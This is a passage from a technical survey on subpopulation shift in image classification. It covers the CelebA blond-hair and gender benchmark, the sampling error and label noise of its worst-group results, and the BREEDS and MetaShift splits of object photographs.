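Of the 94,509 training images of women, 22,880 (24.2%) have the label "blond", compared with 1,387 of the 68,261 images of men (2.0%). To give the four combinations of gender and hair label equal total weight, each image in a group of n_g images gets a weight of 162,770 / (4 × n_g), where 162,770 is the total number of training images. An image of a blond man gets a weight of about 29, roughly 52 times that of an image of a non-blond woman.

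The groups have similar shares in the training and test sets, as *ExMap* (2024) notes, so average test accuracy involves almost no shift apart from the new faces. Worst-group accuracy introduces the shift because it measures accuracy on only one group, usually the blond men.

### How gender helps a model predict hair colour

A model given only a person's gender would always predict "not blond", because most men and most women in the data aren't blond. It would be right on 86.7% of the test images, so an average accuracy of 95% is less impressive than it sounds.

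Gender becomes useful when the hair colour is unclear, for example in dim light or when the hair is light brown. Bayes' theorem describes the effect:

odds of blond = (odds of blond for that gender) × (strength of the evidence from the hair)

Suppose that a certain shade of hair is ten times as common among blond people as among non-blond people, for both men and women. Before considering the shade, the odds that a person is blond are 22,880 / 71,629 ≈ 0.32 for women and 1,387 / 66,874 ≈ 0.021 for men, a ratio of about 15. Seeing the shade multiplies these odds by ten, to 3.2 for a woman and 0.21 for a man, which are probabilities of 76% and 17%. A model that has learnt this pattern classifies the woman as blond and the man as non-blond, although their hair looks the same.

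Using gender to predict hair colour lowers the model's average error as long as the mix of people stays the same as in the training data. It is harmful when blond men are more common than in that data, or when the model has to work equally well for everyone. Weighting the groups equally sets the starting odds of being blond to 1 for both genders, so the prediction depends only on the hair.

The low accuracy on blond men comes partly from a spurious correlation between hair colour and gender, and partly from class imbalance, because blond people are rare overall. A model that ignored gender would start from odds of 24,267 / 138,503 ≈ 0.18 for everyone and would need evidence of strength 5.7 before answering "blond". A model that uses gender needs a strength of 3.1 for women and 48 for men. Balancing the two hair colours should therefore remove some of the problem without any gender labels.

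### The original results

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learnt from other photographs. These are their test accuracies from 2019, in percent:

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (50 passes through the data) | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
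| Stopped after one pass | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Best settings from a wider search | 94.9 | 47.8 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

With standard training, group DRO has no advantage, for the same reason as on the MultiNLI sentence pairs. Both networks classify at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly.

The penalty changes this by preventing the network from fitting every training image. Sagawa and colleagues made it a thousand times stronger than usual. ERM then got only 40.4% of the worst group's training images right, close to its 37.8% on the test images. Because the failure now appeared during training, group DRO could act on it, and reached 93.4% on the worst group in training and 86.7% in testing. The same penalty slightly lowered ERM's accuracy on the worst group, because a network that can't fit every image misclassifies the rare cases first.

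Sagawa and colleagues also tried reweighting, in which training draws images from all four groups equally often. With its best settings, this reached 83.3% accuracy on the worst group and 92.9% on average. Most of the gain over ERM therefore comes from balancing the groups, and group DRO's more elaborate objective adds at most a few points.

Group DRO's best average accuracy is 2 points below ERM's, or about 400 more errors on the 19,962 test images. Since it classifies 74 more blond men correctly, it must make roughly 470 more errors in the other groups, about six for each additional blond man it classifies correctly. Whether that is a good trade depends on which people the model will be used on.

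### What 180 blond men can show

Every worst-group figure in the table is the percentage of 180 blond men classified correctly, so one face changes the figure by 0.56 points. ERM with standard training classified 74 of them correctly, and the best group DRO model classified 160 correctly.

If a model's true accuracy on blond men is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / 180),

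which is 3.7 points at 50% and 2.2 points at 90%. The 95% interval for the best group DRO model runs from about 84% to 93%. The gap of 41 points between it and ERM is far too large to be an accident of sampling. Its lead of 5.6 points over simple reweighting is only ten faces.

Both methods were tested on the same people, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often the methods disagreed. If group DRO was right about ten men whom reweighting got wrong, and never the other way round, the advantage is convincing. But if group DRO was right about 25 men whom reweighting got wrong, and wrong about 15 whom reweighting got right, a difference of this size would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The published accuracies don't distinguish these cases. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the difference, which is probably too large.

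These standard errors are too small because they are calculated as if the 180 images were independent. CelebA has about 20 images per person, so several of the 180 may show the same man under similar conditions. If each blond man appears in five images on average and the model's errors on images of the same man have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the standard error at 50% rises from 3.7 to 5.5 points. Counting the distinct men in this group would be easy and would make the published comparisons more informative.

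*HSFM* (2026) rebuilds the benchmark with two small groups. Its training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women. This tests whether a method can protect more than one minority. However, the test set has only 100 images per group, which raises the standard error to 5 percentage points for a group with 50% accuracy. Taking the lower of two noisy scores also biases the result downward. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in both small groups, the lower of the two measured accuracies will be about 88.3% on average.

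### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers still use the split. The table shows selected results from three of them, with standard errors calculated on the assumption that blond men are the worst group.

| Comparison | Method | Average | Worst group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | ERM | 95.1 | 62.6 | 3.6 |
| | Group DRO | 91.4 | 89.0 | 2.3 |
| | PDE | 92.4 | 91.0 | 2.1 |
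| | ElRep | 92.8 | 91.4 | 2.1 |
| | SCER | 92.7 | 91.4 | 2.1 |
| Luo and colleagues | ERM | 95.5 | 44.6 | 3.7 |
| | MaskTune | 91.3 | 78.0 | 3.1 |
| | SAGE | 90.1 | 85.7 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | ERM | 92.4 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| | Balanced hair colours | 94.1 | 68.9 | 3.5 |
| | Generative classifier | 91.2 | 69.4 | 3.4 |

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes SCER, which uses gender labels during training. SCER compares the network's internal features across groups, discourages the classifier from relying on differences between men and women with the same hair colour, and encourages it to rely on differences between hair colours within a gender. SCER scores 2.4 points above group DRO, a difference of four to five faces, which is within the sampling error. It ties with ElRep, which penalises large values in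 the network's final features. New methods have added 2.5 points to the 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019, but the test set is too small to confirm that this gain is real.

Park and colleagues report a spread of only 0.1 points in SCER's worst-group accuracy, while PDE, which starts with a balanced training set and gradually expands it, has a spread of 0.4. These spreads measure variation between training runs that were all tested on the same images, so a small one doesn't show how the method would do on 180 other blond men. A spread smaller than the effect of one face on the group's accuracy may also mean that another, larger group was sometimes the worst, which is plausible when average accuracy is only 1.3 points higher.

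Luo and colleagues compare methods in a harder setting, where researchers have no group labels for training or choosing a model. SAGE clusters the training images by their visual features and fine-tunes an image generator to produce more images of the rare clusters. It then trains a network on real and artificial images together, and retrains the last layer on an artificial set in which all clusters are equally common. Its accuracy on blond men averaged 85.7% over three runs, which is consistent with 154, 154 and 155 correct classifications. Its lead of 7.7 points over MaskTune, a method that hides the image regions a network relies on most, is just under two standard errors if the results are treated as independent.

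Most of SAGE's gain seems to come from retraining the last layer. Adding the artificial training images without this step raised worst-group accuracy from 44.6% to 49.8%, or nine or ten more faces classified correctly in a single run. Retraining the last layer on artificial images, with no change to the main training set, raised it to between 79.5% and 82.6%, depending on the size of the artificial set. These differences in accuracy are again within sampling error.

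In the same paper, two older methods that train without gender labels, JTT and LfF, reach 81.1% and 77.2% when researchers choose the settings using a validation set with gender labels. Without those labels, they reach 40.6% and 24.4%. Sampling error cannot explain these drops. A method described as needing no group labels may therefore still need them to choose which trained model to keep.

Details of the procedure can matter as much as the choice of method. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on a balanced set of real images, has a published worst-group accuracy of 88.3%. Luo and colleagues obtained 62.8% with a simplified version that draws the balanced set once instead of repeatedly and omits a penalty on the layer's weights. The validation set has only 182 blond men, so a balanced set has 4 × 182 = 728 images. Most images from the other groups are discarded, and which ones remain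 depends partly on luck.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) trains all its models from scratch and chooses settings without gender labels. Its method models images of blond and non-blond people separately, then checks which model fits a new image better. This forces it to represent the whole face and not just the easiest cue. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy is half a percentage point above that of a standard network trained with balanced hair colours, equivalent to classifying 125 blond men correctly instead of 124. This is no evidence that either method is better, although the generative method was far ahead on some of the paper's other datasets.

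In that comparison, balancing hair colours gives an 18-point gain without using any information about gender. This fits the calculation above, in which the rarity of blond hair accounts for part of the problem. It also suggests that papers should compare new methods with class balancing as well as with plain ERM. ERM ranges from 41.1% to 62.6% across the papers, so a large gain may partly reflect a weak baseline.

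### How reliable the labels are

According to Wu and colleagues, CelebA's creators wrote only that a professional labelling company had annotated the images, and gave no definitions or estimates of accuracy. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes the annotators as paid adults. The "male" column therefore records a stranger's yes-or-no judgement of each person's appearance, not how that person describes their own gender.

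Two audits provide some evidence about the quality of CelebA's labels. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 random images for all 40 attributes. They also found 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph of a face, and counted how often CelebA labels the two images differently. In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had three people check 50 positive and 50 negative images per attribute.

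| Attribute | Two annotators disagree (of 1,000) | Duplicates contradict each other (of 5,068) | CelebA agrees with human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 100% |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | 94% |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 94% |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 75% |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 81% |
| Oval face | 466 | 535 | 62% |

For "oval face", the two annotators agreed only slightly more often than if they had guessed at random. Splitting the data by attractiveness or face shape would therefore largely reflect the annotators' personal judgement. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) criticises such categories as subjective or harmful, and says the gender and age labels are often wrong.

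Relative to chance, the 10% disagreement on blond hair is worse than the 14% disagreement on smiling. If both annotators called 15% of people blond at random, they would disagree on only about 25% of the images. Smiling is true for about half of the images, so random labelling would produce 50% disagreement, and the observed 14% is much further below that. Hair colour is continuous, and the annotators had to decide for themselves where dark blond ends and light brown begins.

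CelebA's blond-hair labels disagree in only 2.2% of duplicate pairs. The company that labelled the images may have had clearer instructions than Wu's annotators, or the same person may often have labelled both copies. Comparing duplicates won't detect an error that an annotator makes every time.

High agreement between people doesn't guarantee accurate labels in the dataset either. Wu's annotators disagreed on whether a person had a beard in just 34 of 1,000 images, yet 39.2% of the images they checked that CelebA lists as bearded showed no beard. This check covered only the twelve attributes on which people agree at least 95% of the time, which excludes blond hair.

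*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) describes a search for suspicious labels in a subset of CelebA and estimates that 15% of the images are mislabelled. This figure counts images with at least one wrong tag, so it is not an error rate for any single attribute. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that the hair colour predictions of a second model, trained on images and text, differed from the labels for 1,679 of 3,839 borderline images. These images were chosen because they were hard to classify, and the second model can also be wrong, but the result confirms that many labels near the boundary are debatable.

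### Wrong labels in the smallest group

Even rare labelling errors can make up a noticeable part of a group as small as the blond men. If annotators labelled 0.2% of the non-blond men in the test set as blond, about 15 of the 180 "blond men" would be mislabelled. A model that recognised everyone's hair colour correctly would be marked wrong on all 15 and score about 92% on this group. Methods with about 90% accuracy on blond men would already be close to that score.

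Errors in the gender label can instead make worst-group accuracy too high. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labelled "male" and considered 4.2% of the labels wrong, compared with 0.18% for images labelled as not male. At that rate, about 324 of the 7,715 test images labelled "male" would show women. If a fifth of these women were blond, like the other women in the test set, they would make up about 65 of the 180 "blond men". A model that relies on gender would tend to classify these women correctly, so its worst-group accuracy would overstate its accuracy on actual blond men.

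The true number of errors may be much lower. Terhörst and colleagues found no errors among 50 images labelled "male", though this would happen about 12% of the time even with an error rate of 4.2%. Wu's annotators saw only cropped faces, so they may have misjudged some people they would have labelled correctly after seeing their clothes or hair. Someone could check all 180 test images in an afternoon to get a better estimate.

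Label errors also affect training. A blond woman mislabelled as a man gets a training weight of 29 instead of 1.8. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024), Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues found that with 5% noise in the group annotations, a method that ignores the annotations can beat the best methods that rely on them on several datasets.

### Cues that go with gender

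A large gap between blond women and blond men shows that the model uses something that differs between men and women. This could be face shape, makeup, a beard, clothing or hair length. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) lists the absence of a beard, youth, heavy makeup, lipstick and pale skin as possible spurious cues in this task.

Sagawa and colleagues showed how closely such cues are linked by replacing the "male" column with "wearing lipstick" and adding four columns they considered irrelevant to hair colour, including smiling. Group DRO with these columns still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. Approximate group labels can therefore still be useful. However, because protecting against one cue also protects against cues linked to it, improvement on blond men is weak evidence about which cue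 the model has stopped using.

Hair colour also correlates with other hair-related attributes. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) reports that 46% of blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the others. More than 8% of non-blond people are bald or wear a hat, compared with only about 0.05% of blond people. Short hair also seems more common among non-blond people, but this impression comes from looking at the pictures, since CelebA has no label for hair length.

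A model might therefore have learnt to treat long wavy hair as a sign of blondness. It would do badly on many blond men, and a researcher who looked only at the gender split would conclude that it relies on gender. It would also do badly on short-haired blond women, but the average over the large group of blond women would hide this. Comparing short-haired blond women with long-haired ones could separate the two explanations, but would require new annotations. *DDB* (2025) instead generates artificial images of blond people with short, straight hair, so that the training set contains more such examples.

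Even if a model is equally accurate on blond men and blond women, its accuracy could still differ by age or skin colour, because each group's score is an average over everyone in it. With only 180 images of blond men, dividing the group further soon leaves too few to measure accuracy reliably.

### Smiling, age and the choice of pair

CelebA's 40 columns form 1,560 ordered pairs of label and attribute, and blond hair with gender is an unusually extreme choice. If the label were smiling instead, and if, for illustration, 55% of women and 40% of men smiled, the odds of smiling would differ between the genders by a factor of 1.8, compared with 15 for blond hair. A model would therefore gain little from using gender. The test set would contain about 3,100 smiling men, so the standard error at 50% accuracy would be 0.9 points for that group, compared with 3.7 for blond men. With this pair, a researcher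 would probably find a much smaller gap between groups and could measure it far more precisely.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) includes tasks for both smiling and blond hair. It adds an artificial cue to the photographs for smiling, but uses the natural correlation with gender for blond hair. Researchers can control how strongly an artificial cue, such as a watermark, correlates with the label, and they know exactly which pixels contain it. Gender is spread over the whole face, and the study describes it as arguably the most complex of its spurious features. The study therefore predicts that models will be less severely affected in the hair task. A method that stops a watermark from influencing predictions of smiling may thus fail to stop gender from influencing predictions of hair colour, although both experiments use CelebA.

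Age and gender are another natural pair with measured results. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) reports on a model trained on the full dataset to distinguish old from young people. Women make up 39.5% of the old people but 55.0% of the model's errors on them, and men make up 31.6% of the young people but 57.1% of the errors. These shares imply that the error rate is about 1.9 times as high for old women as for old men, and about 2.9 times as high for young men as for young women. Gender affects the error rate here too, but the disadvantaged groups are large, and men are at a disadvantage only if they are young. Some of the errors may also come from the "young" label, which failed a quarter of Terhörst's checks.

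Making gender the label and blond hair the attribute could change the result, even though the four groups, their sizes and the factor of 15 between the odds would stay the same. A face usually contains many clear signs of gender, and annotators agree on gender much more often than on hair colour. A model would therefore gain less from using the spurious cue, and would probably classify blond men more accurately.

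## Object photographs split by subclass and by context

When a model does badly on new data, it helps to know whether people could do better and how different the new data are. Two collections of object photographs help answer these questions. BREEDS, by Santurkar and colleagues, tests people on a version of the models' task. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) assigns each shift a distance, so researchers can vary the size of the shift and see how accuracy changes.

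### Using class names as the attribute

BREEDS creates subpopulation shifts from ImageNet's class labels, without separate attribute annotations. ImageNet sorts photographs into a thousand classes, many as narrow as "sloth bear". Santurkar and colleagues group similar classes into superclasses such as "bear", train a model to predict the superclass, and test it on different kinds of bear from those used in training. They also suggest splitting other datasets by existing annotations, for example Amazon reviews by brand, Berkeley DeepDrive images by location and CelebA faces by facial attributes.

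WordNet, the existing hierarchy of ImageNet classes, arranges words by meaning, which doesn't always match what objects look like. For example, it groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". Its branch for dogs is 25 times as large as its branch for cats, so two nodes at the same depth can differ greatly in how specific they are. Some nodes also have several parents, which would put one photograph in two superclasses.

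Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract nodes such as "covering" and attached their children to other parents. They removed levels that were too fine by connecting a node's parents directly to its children, and inserted dummy nodes to push some categories further down. They also dropped classes that didn't fit anywhere. In the resulting tree, every node has one parent, and nodes at the same depth are about equally specific.

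A program then takes all nodes at a chosen depth and keeps those with enough ImageNet classes below them. For each node, it draws a fixed number of these classes and randomly assigns half to the source and half to the target. The Living-17 task uses four classes per node. ImageNet has only four kinds of bear, so the program uses all of them, with sloth bears and American black bears in the source and brown bears and polar bears in the target. It also takes four of ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds. The model trains on bloodhounds and Pekinese and is tested on Great Pyrenees and papillons. Without the fixed number, dogs would outnumber bears by more than 25 to one.

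### Accuracy on new subclasses

Santurkar and colleagues built four tasks this way. The number in a task's name is its number of superclasses. These are the accuracies, in percent, of a ResNet-50 trained on the source:

| Task | Subclasses per superclass (source + target) | Source | Target | Target after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 + 10 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 |
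| Entity-30 | 4 + 4 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 |
| Living-17 | 2 + 2 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 |
| Non-living-26 | 2 + 2 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 |

Accuracy drops by 29 to 46 points, far more than the 95% interval on each score, which is at most about 2.5 points. The drop is smallest for Entity-13, even though its superclasses are the broadest ("mammal" covers both tigers and dugongs). This may be because the model is trained on ten subclasses of each superclass instead of two or four, and has fewer superclasses to confuse.

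These are train-to-train comparisons, which rely on random assignment to make source and target about equally hard. This is reasonable for an average over dozens of subclasses on each side, but not for a single superclass, where two subclasses may happen to be harder than the other two. A test-to-test comparison would also be feasible, because source and target have about the same amount of data.

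Retraining the last layer comes close to this. The last layer combines the features from the earlier layers into a score for each superclass. Santurkar and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained the last one on the target's training images. This recovered between 58% (on Entity-13) and 81% (on Living-17) of the drop. Much of the information needed to recognise a polar bear as a bear was therefore already in the features, but the original last layer didn't use it correctly.

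The remaining gap of 6 to 12 points suggests that the features lack some useful information, although some target sets may be slightly harder. The recovered share is slightly inflated because Santurkar and colleagues chose among 13 learning rates by test accuracy. The retraining also uses roughly as many labelled images as the original training, so it is weak evidence of what retraining on a few dozen target photographs would achieve.

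Unlike most of the harmful census shifts, this one is almost entirely covariate, since a clear photograph of a polar bear shows a bear in either domain. But reweighting the source can't correct it, because the source contains no polar bears.

### The human baseline

A large drop in accuracy is a model's failure only if the task can be solved across the shift. If the "fruit" class contained strawberries and pineapples in the source but only acorns in the target, a large drop would not show that networks generalise badly. Santurkar and colleagues checked for this problem by giving crowdworkers a similar task.

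Each worker saw 20 source images from each of two superclasses, shown as two unnamed groups, and sorted 12 new images into those groups. The new images came from the target in the main condition and from the source in a control condition. The researchers paired each superclass with three others chosen at random, had three workers do each task, and paid each worker $0.15 per task. The target condition therefore costs about $23 for Living-17 and $116 for all four benchmark tasks, before platform fees, so other researchers could afford a similar check for their own splits.

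People did well on new source images and only slightly worse on the target. Even without a shift, they did better with the repaired hierarchy than with superclasses that Huh and colleagues made by clustering WordNet automatically. This suggests that the manual repairs made the categories easier to recognise.

The human scores aren't comparable with the accuracies in the table, because choosing between two groups is much easier than choosing among 17. Suppose that a model is right on 58% of the Living-17 target images, and that when it is wrong, it ranks the correct superclass fourth on average. In a random pair, the correct superclass then loses to 3 of the 16 others on those images, so the model's two-way accuracy is

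1 − 0.42 × 3/16 ≈ 92%.

Santurkar and colleagues therefore also score the models on pairs, by checking which of the two superclasses gets the higher probability.

Random pairs can also miss the hardest distinctions. In Entity-30, the source subclasses for "fruit" are strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and the target subclasses include acorns and corn. The task also has a "vegetable" superclass, where many people would put corn. If each superclass is paired with 3 of the 29 others at random, the chance that fruit and vegetables are ever paired is only about 20%.

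The comparison with people is also unfair, because a worker shown bloodhounds and Pekinese can recognise a papillon as a dog from experience, whereas the networks have seen only the source images. The human baseline therefore shows that the labels make sense across the shift, but not that images of two breeds are enough to learn what a dog is.

Because the check covers averages, it also doesn't show how uneven the superclasses are. In Non-living-26, a model trained on laptops and desktop computers is tested on notebooks and hand-held computers, and notebooks are hardly a shift from laptops. For "timepiece", the model trains on digital watches and stopwatches and is tested on digital clocks and parking meters. Reporting human and model accuracy for each superclass would show which parts of the drop deserve attention.

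### BREEDS after pretraining

The scores in the table are from 2020, and the networks were trained only on the source images. Many current vision models are pretrained on millions of images, which almost certainly include polar bears and papillons. Such a model may score well on the target without generalising to anything new, so the split tests unseen subclasses only if researchers control the pretraining data.

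Li and colleagues kept this control by training their generative classifiers from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30. At the same source accuracy, these classifiers had higher target accuracy than the networks from 2020, especially on Entity-30.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) instead uses models already trained on ImageNet, including a vision transformer first trained on 400 million image-text pairs. It uses the BREEDS hierarchy to simulate changes in the mixture of subpopulations, which is subpopulation shift in the narrow sense. The aim is to predict a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability even when the mixture changes.

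*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses all four tasks to test methods that estimate a model's accuracy. Its separate test sets for familiar and new subclasses show whether a method that works for familiar kinds of bear also works for new ones.

### Sorting photographs by context

MetaShift keeps the kind of object the same and changes its surroundings. It uses Visual Genome, whose annotators listed the objects in each photograph. If a photograph shows a cat, a sink and a towel, it goes into both the "cat with sink" set and the "cat with towel" set. Liang and Zou form a set for every tag that occurs with cats, drop sets below a minimum size such as 25 images, and repeat this for other classes.

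The result is 12,868 sets across 410 classes, averaging about 200 images per set. Of the 1,853 contexts, 1,702 are objects, 37 are general settings such as indoors or rainy, and 114 are attributes such as colour or material. Because the sets overlap, anyone building a split has to remove training images that also appear in the test set.

The distance between two sets starts from how many photographs they share:

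overlap(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|).

If 40 cat photographs contain a sink, 30 contain a faucet and 24 contain both, the overlap is 24/30 = 0.8. For each class, Liang and Zou draw a graph with one node per set and link sets by their overlap, ignoring links below a threshold such as 0.1. They then give each set *i* a position x_i that makes

Σ_ij A_ij · ‖x_i − x_j‖²

as small as possible, where A_ij is the overlap of sets i and j. Strongly linked sets therefore end up close together. Putting every set at the same point would make the sum zero, so they also require the positions to be centred on zero and to have a fixed spread along each axis. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard calculation called spectral embedding. The distance *d* between two sets is the straight-line distance between their positions.

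A graph with three sets shows what this adds to the overlap. Suppose "cat with mirror" overlaps equally with "cat with sink" and "cat with bed", which share no photographs with each other. On a single axis, sink is at 0.71, mirror at 0 and bed at −0.71, so sink and bed are 1.41 apart, twice as far as either is from mirror. Overlap alone gives zero for sink and bed, as it does for any two sets without a shared photograph, however long the chain of overlapping sets between them.

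Halving both overlaps would leave these positions unchanged, because the spread is fixed. Distances are therefore relative to the other sets of the same class, so the same distance can mean something different for dogs and for trucks. The calculation also uses only the tags, so it can't account for untagged differences in lighting or camera angle.

### Dogs on shelves

Liang and Zou use the distance in a series of experiments with cats and dogs. The test set is always the same 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. The training set always has 400 images, and its cats come from photographs with sofas or beds. Only the source of the training dogs changes. The model is a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained with ERM.

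| Training dogs appear with | Distance to "dog with shelf" | Accuracy, cat or dog | Accuracy, ten animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet or bed | 0.44 | 0.844 | 0.762 |
| Bag or box | 0.71 | 0.605 | 0.637 |
| Bench or bike | 1.12 | 0.357 | 0.448 |
| Boat or surfboard | 1.43 | 0.240 | 0.265 |

The first model recognises 109 of the 129 dogs and the last only 31. The test images stay the same, so their difficulty can't explain the fall, though it might explain a raw gap between source and target. The training set also stays the same size, so the fall can't be due to less training data. With 129 images, the standard error of a single score is at most 4.4 percentage points, so the fall from 0.844 to 0.240 is far too large to be chance.

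Random guessing would get half of the dogs right, so the last two models do worse than chance. They have probably learnt that indoor photographs show cats, since all their training cats are on or near sofas and beds, while most of their training dogs are presumably outdoors. The results with ten animals support this, because the scores are about as high as with two, even though random guessing would give only 10%. If the models were unable to recognise the dogs, they should do much worse with ten options, so they may be confusing the dogs mainly with cats.

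As the distance to the test set grows across the series, so does the spurious correlation between context and label. In the first experiment, beds appear with both cats and dogs, so a bed is weak evidence of which animal is present. In the last, the furniture distinguishes cats from dogs almost perfectly. A researcher could separate the two effects by keeping the dogs on boats and surfboards but also taking the cats from outdoor photographs. The distance to the test set would still be 1.43, but an indoor setting would no longer predict a cat.

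Dogs on surfboards may also be small or partly hidden in the photographs, which would make them poor training examples for any test. Because the test set contains only dogs, a model that always answers "dog" would score 100%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) similarly objects that accuracy on CounterAnimals, another test of unusual backgrounds, doesn't show whether a model relies on the animal or the background, whether that accuracy is high or low. The paper instead examines which regions of an image affect the prediction, and the same could be done for the dogs with shelves.

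In all four pairs of classes that Liang and Zou tested, ERM did worse as the distance grew, but the distance does not predict how accurate ERM will be. At distances between 1.42 and 1.44, accuracy was 70% on trucks, 73% on horses and 24% on dogs.

A new context isn't always harmful. When Liang and Zou removed cats with faucets and dogs with frisbees from a more varied training set, the model still recognised 98.1% of those cats and 96.6% of those dogs. In the same experiment, dogs photographed with other animals were mostly outdoors, yet training on indoor dogs, such as dogs with sheets, helped the model recognise them more than training on other outdoor dogs did. The indoor dogs may have kept the model from using "indoors" as a sign of a cat.

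### Changing only the proportions

Liang and Zou also built a milder series of shifts, in which every test group occurs in training. Most cats in the training set are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, and only the share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs varies across the series. The training set has 1,700 images, and the test set is always the same 576 images, balanced across the groups.

| Share of minority groups | Minority images in training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group |
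|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 204 | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| 6% | 102 | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 17 | 75.9% | 56.2% |

Halving the minority from 204 to 102 images lowers worst-group accuracy by only 1.4 points, or about two photographs if each group has 144. Reducing it to 17 images lowers accuracy by another 14 points. A modest number of counterexamples therefore seems enough to keep worst-group accuracy fairly high, at least when the model is pretrained. Plain ERM might have needed more, because the software used here gives small domains extra weight even in its version of ERM.

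A second version, built from the COCO photo collection, shows a similar pattern, with worst-group accuracy of 72.2% at a 13% share, 69.8% at 7% and 45.2% at 1%.

### The current MetaShift test

Newer papers use a version of the cat and dog task that tests both animals instead of only dogs. *HSFM* and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) both list 611 training cats with sofas or beds and 512 training dogs with benches or bikes. The test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves. A model that calls everything indoors a cat does well on the cats but badly on the dogs, so its worst-group accuracy is low. A model that always answers "dog" gets every cat wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

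Scores on this version aren't comparable with the 0.357 that Liang and Zou reported for benches and bikes, because it has nearly three times as many training images and a different test set. Its validation set also shows animals with shelves, so researchers who use it to choose settings are using labelled target data. The validation set has only 34 cats, so the standard error for accuracy on cats can be as high as 8.6 points.

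*$A^2$* (2026), a paper on vision transformers that learn without labels, builds a dataset of eight animals, including elephants and zebras, rather than only cats and dogs. It divides each animal's context tags equally between training and testing. For example, training elephants appear with people, ropes, walls or trees, and test elephants with water, umbrellas, cameras or dirt. Varying many contexts at once makes the result less likely to depend on one unusual context, but it also makes the distance between training and test contexts harder to interpret.

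### Subclass compared with context

BREEDS better controls which examples go into training and test, because it splits subclasses at random and averages over many of them. MetaShift offers better control over the size of the shift, because the task and even the test images can stay the same as the shift varies. BREEDS can also vary the size of the shift, by using narrower or broader superclasses, but this changes the prediction task as well.

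Splitting photographs by subclass can also change their context, and vice versa. Polar bears differ from black bears in colour, but their photographs also show snow more often. In MetaShift, which splits by context, dogs on surfboards may belong to different breeds from dogs next to cabinets. The annotations can't be used to measure this overlap, because ImageNet's class labels don't include the surroundings and Visual Genome's "dog" label doesn't include the breed.

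BREEDS and MetaShift use real photographs, which makes them more realistic than artificially altered images, but the way they select those photographs is less realistic. Few people would collect pictures of bears and leave out every brown bear. Liang and Zou concede that a dog collection with only indoor images would be rare, while one with 80% indoor images is plausible. Their series with changing proportions is closer to what a developer is likely to face. BREEDS is more realistic for products, because new kinds of car or phone appear after a model has been trained.

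The annotators' vocabulary limits both constructions in different ways. In BREEDS, it determines which subclasses exist. ImageNet has far more classes for dogs than for cats, so a researcher can build many different dog splits but only a few cat splits. Each photograph does at least have a single class label, so there is little doubt about which side of the split it belongs on.

MetaShift depends on annotators noticing and naming everything relevant in the scene. If they overlooked a shelf behind a dog, the photograph won't appear in "dog with shelf" and may end up in the training set. Because COCO has only 80 object categories, Liang and Zou had to define "indoor" by the presence of objects such as furniture and kitchen items, so a cat on a bare floor would have no context.

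Liang and Zou argue that such noise makes the splits more realistic, since real collections are rarely pure. This is plausible for a stray outdoor photograph in an indoor training set, but not for a mislabelled test image, because a correct prediction is then counted as an error. Checking the current version's 460 test photographs by hand would take a few hours and would give MetaShift part of the human checking that crowdworkers gave BREEDS.

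## Comparing training methods across splits and combining attributes

Giving the worst group more weight helped on CelebA but not on New York's police records. To look for a pattern that would predict the result on a new dataset, Yang and colleagues ran 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models in total. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one that did best on validation data, and retrained it three times. They tuned ERM the same way as the other algorithms, so gains over it are unlikely to reflect a weak baseline.

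### How much shift each dataset contains

The benchmark includes several datasets from earlier sections. The new ones include Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and CivilComments, where a model detects toxic online comments and the attribute is the demographic groups a comment mentions. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays from hospitals in Stanford and Boston, respectively.

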